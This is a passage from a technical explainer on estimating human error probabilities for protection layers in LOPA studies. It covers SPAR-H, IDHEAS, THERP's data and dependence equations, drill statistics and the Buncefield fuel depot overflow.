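Analysts are often tempted to leave out the diagnosis, as a LOPA team does when it assumes the operator "just closes the valve". In Kelly and Boring's example, operators must restore a plant's cooling water with just enough time, high stress and high complexity. They treat the diagnosis as simple enough to ignore, and the action alone gives 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1. If the same factors applied to diagnosis as well, the total would be about 0.6. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the NRC's handbook for analysts, now warns against routinely excluding diagnosis, because most of the failures in the NRC's models involve much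 more thought than pushing a switch.

Analysts can also overstate the error probability by counting one weakness twice. A poor procedure makes a task harder, so an analyst might apply both the multiplier of 5 for the procedure and the multiplier of 2 for complexity. NRC's rule is to adjust only one factor for each underlying cause, so in this case only the procedure multiplier applies.

Very small error probabilities need scrutiny too. Enough favourable multipliers can produce a probability of one in a million, but at that level the unlikely mistakes the analyst left out may matter more than the ones in the calculation. NRC recommends a floor of 0.00001 for a single error. More time helps only if something causes people to change their minds, and NRC points out that the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, had many hours available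 and still made mistakes.

#### The same accident with another method

Boring and colleagues repeated the Deepwater Horizon calculation with Petro-HRA, a version of SPAR-H that Norwegian researchers adapted for the oil industry. Petro-HRA uses a single base probability of 0.01 and its own multipliers. From the same evidence, it gave a probability of 1.0 for failing to detect the kick, compared with 0.11 from SPAR-H. Boring and colleagues suggest that Petro-HRA may be more cautious because its designers meant it for predicting accidents rather than analysing past ones.

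A LOPA analyst could not treat these answers as interchangeable, because one is almost good enough for the usual credit of 0.1 and the other means that the crew provides no protection. To find out which answer is right, somebody has to compare the predictions with what people actually do, as an earlier international study did for several such methods.

### A formula for alarm responses

Bridges and colleagues have turned SPAR-H into a formula for quickly testing human response layers. Their consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute, holds the copyright. The formula isn't an industry standard, and its multipliers are based partly on the consultancy's internal data.

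The main addition is a term for practice. If $n$ is the number of times a year that an operator practises the response, counting both drills and real alarms, the practice factor is

$$PF = \left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6} + 0.4 \times \left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2$$

The analyst multiplies a baseline of 0.0008 by the practice factor and by the multipliers for the other conditions. With one practice a year, the practice factor is about 27.5. If the other conditions are all as they should be, the PFD is 0.0008 × 27.5 = 0.022.

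Few sites are that good. Bridges and colleagues regard slight fatigue, from working more than eight hours a day, as normal in the process industry, and it doubles the error rate. High stress doubles it again. A procedure that is more than 90% accurate but badly formatted triples it:

| Conditions, added one after another | Calculation | PFD | Credit in LOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One practice a year | 0.0008 × 27.5 | 0.022 | 0.1 |
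| Slight fatigue and high stress | 0.022 × 2 × 2 | 0.088 | 0.1 |
| Badly formatted procedure | 0.088 × 3 | 0.26 | None |

Because of the cap at 0.1, the formula is best understood as a pass-or-fail test. A site with a result of 0.022 gets no more credit than a site with 0.088, although its error probability could rise much further before it failed the test.

A site that fails can use the formula to compare remedies. In the last row of the table, the depot could return to 0.088 by rewriting the procedure, or reach 0.09 by having every operator practise six times a year instead of once. Rewriting the procedure once is much cheaper than running five extra drills a year for each operator.

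Conditions common in ordinary plants can rule out credit. A 12-hour shift has a multiplier of 5, so an operator who works such shifts and practises once a year has a PFD of 0.11 and earns no credit, even if everything else is perfect. Written procedures that are no more than 75% accurate, which Bridges and colleagues consider normal for the industry, get a multiplier of 20. That alone raises a PFD of 0.022 to 0.44. A site could avoid this penalty by writing a good troubleshooting guide for the alarm, which Bridges and colleagues require anyway.

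These results don't fit well with their own screening questions, which let a site use the default of 0.1 without a calculation. None of the questions covers fatigue or practice, so the same response by an operator on 12-hour shifts could pass the screening but fail the calculation. A cautious site would check shift lengths and drill records before accepting the default.

The size of the practice effect is also questionable. Bridges and colleagues give no derivation for the formula, and it produces lower error probabilities than they say people can achieve. They put the lower limit for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at about one failure in ten "or a little better", even with excellent control of all the factors, but the formula gives 0.022 with one practice a year. Because they cap the credit at 0.1, the low estimate doesn't directly affect the LOPA result, but it may lead to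 credit for some responses that shouldn't qualify.

According to Bridges and colleagues, a trained specialist needs about 15 minutes to apply the method to one response. A drill takes about as long, and they think it is probably the better use of the time. The formula remains useful for a plant that is still being designed, which has no operators to drill yet.

#### The petrol tank again

Suppose the depot's operators each practise the alarm response four times a year. Their practice factor is about 12, which gives a PFD of 0.0096. But five minutes is barely adequate, which multiplies the PFD by 10 to 0.096, and this just passes. Slight fatigue would double it to 0.19, and the depot would lose the credit.

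If the depot lowers the alarm to give the operator ample time to respond, the multiplier of 10 no longer applies. With slight fatigue, the PFD is then 0.019, which passes comfortably. Lowering the alarm improves the result more than any realistic number of extra drills.

### What IDHEAS changes

NRC has developed a newer family of methods called IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the general framework. IDHEAS-ECA, a version for assessing particular events and plant conditions, followed in 2022. It hasn't replaced SPAR-H, and NRC's analysts may use either.

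SPAR-H divides the human part of a task into diagnosis and action, while IDHEAS-ECA divides it into five functions: detecting a cue, understanding the situation, deciding what to do, carrying out the action, and coordinating with other teams. The analyst identifies which functions each critical step requires, then assesses the conditions that could make each one fail. For instance, a dim alarm light would affect detection, while a stuck gauge that contradicts the alarm would affect understanding. The analyst therefore has to say how a bad condition would cause an error, whereas an analyst using SPAR-H only judges whether the condition is present.

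IDHEAS-ECA also handles time differently. In SPAR-H, the analyst chooses a category such as "barely adequate". IDHEAS-ECA treats both the time available and the time required as uncertain, and calculates the probability $P_t$ that the operator runs out of time. The probability of failure for all other reasons is $P_c$, and the two combine as

$$HEP = 1 - (1 - P_c) \times (1 - P_t)$$

If an operator has a 0.03 chance of making a mistake and a 0.05 chance of being too slow, the overall probability of failure is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.08.

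This can overturn the result of a simple time test. In the earlier example, the response took 18 minutes and 20 were available, so it passed with 2 minutes to spare. Bridges and colleagues would regard the 18 minutes as a cautious estimate. But if it were only the average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, about 16% of responses would take longer than 20 minutes. Slow responses alone would then put the PFD above 0.1, even if the operator made no mistakes. A site that times its drills should therefore look at the slow responses as well as the average.

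The source of the error probabilities has also changed. In an earlier IDHEAS method for reactors running at power, NRC relied on probabilities that a panel of experts had estimated. The IDHEAS-ECA report contains a collection of human error data, and NRC supplies software that calculates the probability from the analyst's assessment. IDHEAS-ECA also covers situations that older methods did not, such as shutdown and the use of portable emergency equipment.

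The advantages are less certain for a chemical plant, because the NRC developed the method for nuclear plants. The five functions seem to carry over easily, since a depot operator also has to detect, understand, decide and act. But the same error rates may not apply at a fuel depot, which has fewer staff and different training.

### Does the calculation distract from prevention?

Standards such as IEC 61511 require numbers, so engineers look for ways to treat an operator like a piece of equipment with a failure rate. Chambers warns that concentrating on the estimate can divert attention from finding barriers against errors the team has already identified. For example, a team could spend a day debating whether to rate time pressure at 0.4 or 0.6 in HEART instead of looking for a way to give the operator five more minutes.

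Analysts often find ways to reduce errors during the task analysis, which has to come before the probability estimate. At Ellis's chemical works, the company had analysed the unloading procedure and improved both the equipment and the instructions before anybody estimated a probability. Petro-HRA ends with a step for reducing the errors that the analyst has found. Sandia National Laboratories also intended the THERP handbook to help users recognise equipment, procedures and policies that make errors more likely, so that plants could consider improving them.

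This reply works only if somebody analyses the task, and Chambers reports that companies rarely do so for LOPA. Analysts often take an error probability from a published source without considering what would cause the error at their own site. It is easier to skip that step with SPAR-H than with THERP, because SPAR-H is mainly a way of quantifying failures that somebody else has already defined.

The number can still be useful. In the depot's event tree, it showed that a clearer instruction would help far more than a clearer label, which a team listing possible improvements might not have guessed. The danger is greatest when a result just misses a limit. A team with a calculated PFD of 0.12 can get below 0.1 by changing the shift pattern, or by deciding that the operators aren't tired. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a reviewer should ask what has changed at the plant.

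## The evidence behind human error rates

An analyst who enters 0.1 for an operator's response and a specialist who multiplies a base probability by factors for stress and fatigue both rely on somebody having found out how often operators fail. Embrey and Henderson named the lack of reliable data as a major problem when they looked for the probability that an operator fails to answer a tank alarm. Much of what analysts use instead is expert judgement, some of it more than forty years old. The few measurements that exist support the usual figure fairly well, but only for part of the operator's task.

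### Where the 0.1 comes from

No single experiment seems to have produced the 0.1 error rate. Analysts can arrive at it in several ways, but none starts from a count of failed alarm responses at chemical plants.

One source of human error rates is THERP's diagnosis curve, which Bridges and colleagues cite for a 0.1 chance of a wrong diagnosis in 10 minutes. In a 2006 review of the main methods, the NRC described THERP's time curves as based on expert judgement.

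In a 1980 draft of the handbook, Sandia National Laboratories gave no probability for errors of judgement, meaning wrong decisions by operators who had read their instruments correctly. There were too few data, and Sandia thought nobody could estimate such a probability until plants and simulators had supplied many more. The final edition came out only three years later.

The figure of 0.1 can also come from rounding. Bridges expects a PFD of about 0.05 for an alarm response under the best conditions, and rounds it up to 0.1 because LOPA works in powers of ten. An analyst who rounds to the nearest power of ten would write 0.1 for anything between about 0.03 and 0.3. The extra requirements of SIL 1 are also a practical reason not to claim a PFD below 0.1, however well the operators perform.

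The 1980 draft uses the same figure, 0.1, for the probability that a checker with a written list misses an error in someone else's work. Sandia had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, and it kept the value from WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975, because it had found no data to justify changing it. The factory inspectors in the studies it consulted missed 10% to 70% of defects, so 0.1 is at the favourable end of that range. Sandia argued that checkers in nuclear plants are less passive than factory inspectors and usually know what they are looking for. That may be true, but this 0.1 is also a judgement, and it concerns a different task, so it doesn't corroborate the figure for alarm responses.

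### The data in the THERP handbook

THERP grew out of work on nuclear weapons. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) reports that Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia spent the 1960s collecting data on human performance, mainly to help ensure that weapons were assembled reliably. In 1969 Swain and Jens Rasmussen, of the Danish laboratory Risø, discussed whether the method would suit nuclear power, and by 1975 it was part of WASH-1400.

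Sandia National Laboratories wrote in the draft that "hardly any" error probabilities had been recorded for tasks in nuclear plants. American plants had to report errors that led to certain events, but nobody counted the errors that staff corrected in time or how often they did the same task properly, and both counts are needed to calculate an error rate.

Swain and Guttmann supplemented nuclear plant data with data from other kinds of work. They ranked their sources by relevance, with nuclear plants first, followed by plant simulators, the process industries, similar jobs elsewhere, field studies and, last, university experiments with artificial tasks. In general, the more relevant sources had less data.

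The values for reading instruments show how they turned a measurement into an entry in a table:

| Task | Measured error rate | Value in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a dial | 60 errors in 2,520 readings, or 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Reading a digital display | 4 errors in 800 readings, or 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Reading a number and writing it down | 0.004 | 0.002 |

In the dial study, British naval petty officers read power meters from various distances, and the error rate of 0.024 comes from the readings at 30 inches. The experimenters counted a reading as wrong if it was more than one digit out. Sandia reasoned that a nuclear operator seldom needs that much precision, and other experiments suggested that a slightly looser tolerance would cut the errors about tenfold. That gave 0.0024, and Sandia settled on 0.003, the value in WASH-1400. Each step is reasonable, but only the 0.024 was measured,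 and the final value is one-eighth of that.

The other two adjustments also lowered the measured rate, mostly on the grounds that operators are under less time pressure than the people in the experiments. Sandia said it had tried to err on the pessimistic side overall, and that it fully expected people to find inaccuracies. Its adjustments were small by the standards of the time. In 1962 Payne and Altman had multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008 to estimate errors in maintenance, a 125-fold reduction.

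Other entries rested on even less evidence. The draft assumes that people use a checklist properly only half the time. This estimate came from observations in several industries, and some reviewers already thought it too optimistic. Reliability analysts of weapon systems had for years assigned an error probability of 0.01 to almost every individual action because they had nothing more specific.

In fairness, Sandia National Laboratories was open about the handbook's methods and claimed only that its probabilities should be adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for "gross comparisons among plants". Sandia still called them "estimated" probabilities in the abstract of the 1983 edition. A LOPA analyst relies much more heavily on such a figure when using it to decide whether a petrol tank needs a SIL 1 or a SIL 2 trip.

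### From control rooms to chemical plants

These values reached chemical plants partly through SPAR-H and the alarm-response formula that Bridges and colleagues based on it.

Sandia considered running a chemical plant or refinery very similar to running a nuclear plant, and made extensive use of process-industry error data in its nuclear error tables, including figures from Trevor Kletz of ICI. A chemical company that takes an error rate from a nuclear table may therefore be using an adjusted version of an old chemical-industry figure.

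This makes the transfer less odd than it looks, but it still calls for caution. Embrey and Henderson warn that a probability from a nuclear power station may not hold in a refinery, where the pressures on operators are likely to be different. Boring and colleagues note that nobody has calibrated SPAR-H's multipliers for use outside nuclear power. The handbook's assumptions about staff may not fit either, since its basic values are for people with at least six months in the job. Under the 1980 draft, the analyst assumes that in an abnormal event a shift supervisor is present after 5 minutes and another qualified operator after 20, whereas a fuel depot at night may have only one operator and no one coming to help.

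Agreement between several methods may not be independent support for an error rate, because the methods can share the same underlying judgements. In its 2006 review, the NRC compared the origin of the numbers in eight methods and found that six relied largely on judgement. Two of those six took their values from THERP or extrapolated them from it, so similar answers from THERP and these two methods may reflect a single set of judgements. SPAR-H's developers drew on event statistics, but they also compared their values with those in existing methods.

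### Tests against what operators did

Judgements can still be right, and researchers have tested some of them. In the best-known test, published by Barry Kirwan and colleagues in 1997, 30 practising analysts each estimated 30 error probabilities for which the researchers had real data. Ten analysts used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method, from Britain. For 23 of the analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the real values. Across all 30, an average of 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the real values.

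More than a quarter of the estimates missed the true error rate by more than a factor of ten, which is a generous margin. If people fail once in a hundred attempts, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as a success. The analysts could tell difficult tasks from easy ones, which is useful for deciding what to improve, but the result gives little support for quoting error rates to two significant figures.

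Gore, Dukelow and colleagues (1995), in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, used a much larger set of observations. ASEP is a shortened version of THERP that Swain published in 1987. American reactor operators have to requalify in a simulator, where an examiner passes or fails each operator on each critical task. The examination reports covered 4,071 such tasks, of which operators failed 45, a rate of 0.011.

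The researchers had hoped to compare failure rates for different types of task, but 45 failures were too few to divide up. Instead, licensing examiners used ASEP to predict the error probability for 162 randomly chosen tasks and all 45 failed ones. The predictions averaged about twice the observed failure rate. Low predictions were about right, and most of the overestimate came from tasks with high predicted probabilities. The researchers also rejected, at a significance level near 1%, the hypothesis that the predictions were unrelated to the true rates.

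That is a good result for a method based mainly on judgement, and it is encouraging for LOPA too because the errors were on the cautious side. But the predictions covered only what operators do after diagnosis, so the study did not test the diagnosis curve. The operators knew they were being examined, and Gore and colleagues draw no conclusion about real accidents. The predictors had also spent years watching operators take such examinations, and an ordinary analyst might not do as well.

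A later international study came closer to testing diagnosis. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents at Halden in Norway, including easier and harder versions of the same fault, while teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. Predictions from different methods for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. The study provided a good deal of evidence about which tasks the crews found difficult and why, but much less about failure rates, because even if all fourteen crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%.

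Larger collections of simulator results should eventually help. The NRC developed the SACADA database with an American nuclear plant, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has a similar one, HuREX. Both record how crews perform in simulator sessions, including their successes, so they provide the count of attempts that Swain and Guttmann lacked. For its newer IDHEAS methods, the NRC has also compiled simulator and operating data, published experiments and some results from outside the nuclear industry, but it still includes expert judgement on error probabilities. The simulator crews in these databases run reactors, which is the main drawback for a fuel depot.

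### How far analysts disagree

Two analysts can also use the same method and get different answers. In a follow-up to the Halden study, with crews from an American plant, more than one team of analysts applied each method. Teams using the same method sometimes arrived at quite different probabilities, often because they had understood the task differently before they consulted the tables. Boring and colleagues report a similar experience in the Norwegian oil industry. The developers of Petro-HRA started from SPAR-H because the other methods in use there had produced unreasonably high error probabilities or had given different analysts different results.

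LOPA teams usually have no such method, and their estimates can vary enormously. *A Case Study in Human Reliability* (Aiken and Lakhiani, 2017) describes how the food and agriculture company Cargill compared its own LOPA studies of unloading hazardous liquids from tankers and portable tanks. The frequency of the initiating event differed by as much as three orders of magnitude between processes that seemed identical, which is the difference between an error every year and an error every thousand years. The teams had made different assumptions and started from different failure rates.

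The final risks in these studies were of a similar order of magnitude. If the starting frequencies were a thousand times apart, later steps in the calculations must have offset most of the difference. Some teams may have counted a precaution, such as a special hose fitting, as a reason for a low starting frequency, while others counted it as a protection layer. Teams may instead have kept adjusting their figures until they reached the company's target. Either way, the similar totals are not evidence that the human error rates were right.

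Aiken and Lakhiani used HEART to work out uniform frequencies for all the sites. From this work, the company also learned which steps mattered most and which conditions were most likely to cause an error. The uniform frequencies are a clear improvement because a manager can now compare two sites and see differences between the plants rather than between the analysts. But the frequencies could still be wrong at every site, and only observations at the sites could show whether they are.

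### Ninety-eight drills

Bridges and colleagues prefer to measure operators' performance directly. They report drills on twelve critical alarms at three chemical sites, one each in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. American nuclear operators must take a test on abnormal procedures every year, but such testing is uncommon in the chemical industry.

In each drill, a supervisor, an engineer or a safety coordinator printed a card that described an alarm and gave the maximum allowable response time (MART), then handed it to an operator chosen at random, usually with little warning. The operator had to work out the right response and carry it out within the MART, while the other person timed it. A drill took about 15 minutes. Staff at each site resisted the drills at first but came to like them because each one reminded everyone nearby what to do.

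There were 98 tests, and the operators passed them all:

| Company | Alarms | Tests per alarm | Total tests | Average response (minutes) | MART (minutes) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 or 12 | 18 | 2.2 to 2.3 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4.9 to 6.3 | 15 or 30 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 60 | 4.9 to 7.0 | 15 | 0 |

The average response never took more than half the time available. Bridges and colleagues record an observed PFD of zero for each alarm and treat all twelve responses as validated for the usual LOPA value of 0.1.

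#### What a clean record can show

A response that fails occasionally can still pass a few tests in a row. If it fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A response with a PFD of 0.1 would pass five tests 59% of the time, and one that fails three times in ten would still pass all five 17% of the time.

To find out how bad a response could be despite a clean record, one looks for the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

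$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 98 | 3% |

A site needs 29 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1, or 46 tests if one operator fails. None of the twelve alarms had more than 12 tests, so none has enough on its own. For each of company B's alarms, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.45.

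Together, the 98 tests are much stronger evidence. If the operators failed one time in ten, the chance of 98 successes in a row would be about 1 in 30,000. But pooling the tests assumes that all twelve responses, across three companies and three sites, are equally reliable. When the tests are pooled within each company instead, the upper limits on the failure rate are 15% for A, 14% for B and 5% for C, so only company C has enough tests of its own to show a rate below 10%.

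The three sites believe pooling is justified because the results were the same for every operator and every alarm. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, with no failures and only 5 to 12 tests per alarm, a good response and a mediocre one would often look identical. Pooling makes more sense for alarms that call for the same kind of action on similar equipment by people with the same training, and the sites suggest sorting the responses into such groups before pooling.

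They also suggest that testing 5% to 10% of the possible combinations of operator and alarm may be enough. That depends on how many combinations there are. A unit with 20 operators and 12 alarms has 240, so a 5% sample is 12 tests and a 10% sample is 24. If the operators passed them all, the upper limits on the error rate would be 22% and 12%. A small unit should therefore base its sample on the number of tests it needs rather than on a percentage.

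#### Stress

An operator holding a card in a drill knows there is no real danger. Bridges and colleagues accept that a real alarm would be more stressful, and advise sites to double the failure rate they observe. Doubling has no effect when the observed rate is zero, but a site could double the upper limit on the rate instead. For the pooled drills that gives 0.06, which is still below 0.1. To show a rate below 0.1 after doubling, a site would need 59 tests without a failure instead of 29.

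The doubling is a judgement. Bridges and colleagues take it from SPAR-H, where it applies to high but not extreme stress. In the 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, Sandia National Laboratories also doubled the error rate of experienced staff under moderately high stress, but only for tasks that follow a procedure step by step. For tasks in which the operator has to keep interpreting the situation and making decisions, it multiplied the rate by 5. With that multiplier, the pooled limit of 3% becomes 15%, and even 98 clean drills would not be enough. Doubling seems fair for an alarm with one clear instruction, but it is harder to defend if the operator must first work out which of several instruments to believe.

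#### Noticing the alarm

The operator also learns of the alarm from the card. Bridges and colleagues say that the drills did not measure the chance of missing the alarm. The drills also did not test whether the sensor and the alarm would have worked.

This leaves less room than the 98 successes suggest. Suppose the operators fail 6% of the time once they know about the alarm, which is the doubled limit. The total is then below 0.1 only if they miss no more than about 4% of alarms:

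$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.94 \approx 0.10$$

The draft THERP handbook estimates a 0.0001 chance that an operator in a nuclear control room will ignore a single alarm when no others are sounding. Missed alarms would hardly matter at that rate, but the estimate may not apply to other kinds of plant.

A site could get better evidence from its own control system records. Embrey and Henderson describe a refinery that searched these records to find how often operators responded to an alarm within an acceptable time. The records covered large numbers of real alarms, which operators had to notice without the artificial conditions of a drill. They did not show what else was happening at the time, so Embrey and Henderson proposed that staff note the conditions by hand alongside the automatic log. In a simulator, an experimenter can vary a single condition, such as the time available, and see how the failure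 rate changes.

Near-miss reports are another possible source, because they include occasions when an operator nearly failed to stop an accident, but they are useful only if people file them. Bridges and colleagues think a site probably needs more than 15 reported near misses for every loss before it can validate an error rate from these reports alone.

### What a site can claim

The observations fit a failure probability of about 0.1 for a trained operator who has noticed a clear alarm, knows what to do and has time to do it. If anything, 0.1 looks pessimistic for that part of the task, since reactor operators failed about 1% of their examined tasks and the chemical operators failed none of their 98 drills. The rest of the 0.1 has to cover missed alarms, wrong diagnoses, stress and faulty equipment, for which the evidence is mostly judgement. The value is therefore a reasonable order of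 magnitude under good conditions, but the evidence gives no reason to think that an operator who is tired, alone or short of time would do as well.

HSE thinks an error rate of 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care, but a site would need 299 clean tests to demonstrate it, before any allowance for stress. Suppose the fuel depot has eight operators and drills each of them on the tank alarm four times a year, for a total of 32 tests a year. If nobody fails, the depot can show a rate below 0.1 within the first year. By the end of the second, it can show this even after doubling the rate to allow for stress. Showing 0.01 would take more than nine years. By then some of the operators would have left and the depot would probably have changed its screens, so the oldest tests would no longer be evidence of how operators currently respond.

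## When human checks fail together

Drills and simulator tests measure how often one person fails at one task, but many plants rely on several people checking each other. Suppose the fuel depot has a second person check the free space in the tank before each weekly delivery. The operator gets it wrong once in a hundred fills, and so would the checker, working alone. Multiplying the two rates gives one uncorrected error in 10,000 fills, or about one every 190 years. The multiplication is valid only if the checker is no more likely to fail when the operator has failed, and this is rarely true.

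Two human checks can fail together if both people read the same instrument. If the gauge shows 15 metres when the petrol stands at 17, both will overestimate the free space, and so would a third person. The same operator may also do both checks, watching the level and then responding to the alarm. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* that operators may be reluctant to check each other, and that a checker tends to believe an experienced colleague has done the job correctly. Two people are also likely to fail together if they learned the task from the same faulty procedure or are both rushed on a busy night.

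Human reliability specialists call this dependence, meaning that one failure makes another more likely.

### THERP's dependence equations

THERP allows for dependence by raising the error probability of the second task. If $N$ is the chance of failing that task on its own, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence and calculates the chance of failing it after the first task has failed. For the depot, the last column multiplies the result by the operator's 0.52 errors a year:

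| Dependence | Chance that the second task fails too | With N = 0.01 | Uncorrected errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 0.01 | 0.0052 |
| Low | $(1 + 19N)/20$ | 0.06 | 0.031 |
| Moderate | $(1 + 6N)/7$ | 0.15 | 0.079 |
| High | $(1 + N)/2$ | 0.505 | 0.26 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula, in which $a$ is the degree of dependence:

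$$P = a + (1 - a) \times N$$

The value of $a$ is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. With moderate dependence, it is as if the checker repeats the operator's error one time in seven and works independently the other six.

The formula limits how much a second person can reduce the risk of error. Even a checker who never made a mistake alone would miss one error in seven under moderate dependence and half under high dependence. Cutting $N$ from 0.01 to 0.001 barely changes the moderate result, from 0.151 to 0.144. The depot would gain far more by giving the checker a different instrument than by providing more training.

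A moderately dependent check is still worth having. Without a check, the depot needed a trip with a PFD below 0.00019, which is SIL 3, to meet its tolerance of 0.0001 overflows a year. The check cuts the operator's errors to 0.079 a year, and the trip then needs a PFD of about 0.0011, just inside SIL 2. An analyst who assumed full independence would specify a less reliable trip, with a PFD of 0.0066.

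#### How good are the equations?

The analyst chooses the level by judging how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time. The weights are also judgements. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended that others revise them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure the weights, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's 14% for moderate dependence. These results are very preliminary. Each estimate is based on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which a student failed both actions. Every pair in the table had at least one such double failure, and a pair with none would have given an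 estimate of zero. The students were also carrying out successive steps of their own task rather than checking somebody else's.

Analysts can also apply dependence too freely. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, a conference paper with guidance for users of that method, starts from the premise that analysts should not expect to need dependence adjustments often. For example, if an analyst has already raised two error probabilities because of poor training, adding dependence for the same reason would count the training twice. The warning is fair for detailed analyses, but the usual mistake in LOPA studies of fuel depots has been to leave dependence out altogether.

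### The Buncefield explosion

A petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire overflowed on 11 December 2005, even though the depot had a level gauge with three alarms and a separate switch meant to stop the flow automatically. The COMAH (control of major accident hazards) Competent Authority, which consisted of HSE and the Environment Agency, published the official account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials had ended.

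A pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to Tank 912 at 18:50 on the Saturday. At 03:05 the level on the control room screen stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and the vapour spread in the still air into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed the cloud and alerted the staff. Somebody pressed the fire alarm button at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

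The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, perhaps because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion, which made Buncefield Britain's costliest industrial disaster.

#### Three alarms on one gauge

The supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, far more time than they needed, but they had no cue to act. The "user", "high" and "high-high" alarms all took their signal from the gauge, and its reading had stuck below all three alarm levels.

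If a LOPA team had credited the supervisor with a PFD of 0.1 for watching the screen and another 0.1 for answering each of the three alarms, the four credits would have multiplied to 0.0001. With the gauge stuck, the true combined PFD was close to 1, because the supervisor's checks could work only if somebody noticed that the reading had stopped changing.

That was unlikely. The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to act and did not watch the level continuously. Their one screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack with four others. They also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, partly because of a poor handover between shifts. Nobody told them when the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

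The gauge software might have helped, since the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a function that compared the intended movement of a tank's level with the actual movement and could raise an alarm if they differed. The function apparently wasn't set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and the operators had not been using it as intended. The COMAH Competent Authority mentions a similar alarm only as a feature of later versions of the software, so it is unclear how much the installed version could have done.

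#### The switch and its padlock

The high-level switch had its own sensor, so on paper it was independent of the gauge. Raising its test lever set off the alarm circuit, and the tester was then supposed to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch could no longer detect a high level. That lower position was meant for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level, and it had no use on Tank 912.

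Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, left the padlock off. Its staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made its purpose clear, and nobody at the depot knew it either. Staff there tested the switch periodically, which a LOPA team would normally treat as evidence for a low PFD, but each test could leave the switch disabled.

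Each company in this chain assumed that somebody else had understood the switch. Motherwell relied on TAV for the information, and the depot relied on Motherwell for the work. The same misplaced trust weakens a colleague's check, but here it was between organisations.

#### What the gauge and the switch had in common

Motherwell installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same site managers were responsible for both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Sometimes the supervisors freed it themselves, and sometimes they called Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. The staff did not log the faults consistently, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

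The gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 times a year. An analyst who assumed that it stuck once in ten years, as in the petrol tank example, would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 500. The supervisors had presumably coped the first 13 times, though there may have been no delivery under way on some of those occasions. A run of successful rescues like this is evidence that the gauge needs replacing, but people can easily take it as evidence that the operators will always catch the problem.

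The COMAH Competent Authority found that the depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was failing, and more on the gauge because the switch often did not work. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. The investigators traced both failures to management. The site's throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, and had no proper written system for filling tanks. Outside auditors had checked that management systems existed, but not whether anyone followed them.

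The courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Buncefield response*.

### Fifteen LOPA studies of fuel tanks

After Buncefield, British fuel sites had to work out how reliable their overfill protection needed to be, and they sent LOPA studies to HSE. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) surveyed 15 of these studies and reviewed seven in detail in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, published as HSE research report RR716. They replaced the names of the seven companies with Company A to Company G.

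In 11 of the 15 studies, the protection consisted of an alarm from the gauge and a second, separate alarm at a higher level. An operator had to respond to both. Only four sites had a trip that closed the valve automatically.

The analysts usually gave the gauge equipment a PFD of 0.1 and the operator's response to its alarm another 0.1. They had copied both values from the standard, BS EN 61511-3, without evidence that these applied to the site. Chambers and colleagues found that this reliance on the standard's tables was the most common problem in the studies. They viewed studies that had used HEART properly more favourably, since that at least made the analyst consider local conditions.

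Many of the layers also shared components:

- At Company B, two alarms sent their signals through the same programmable controller, so one fault could silence both.
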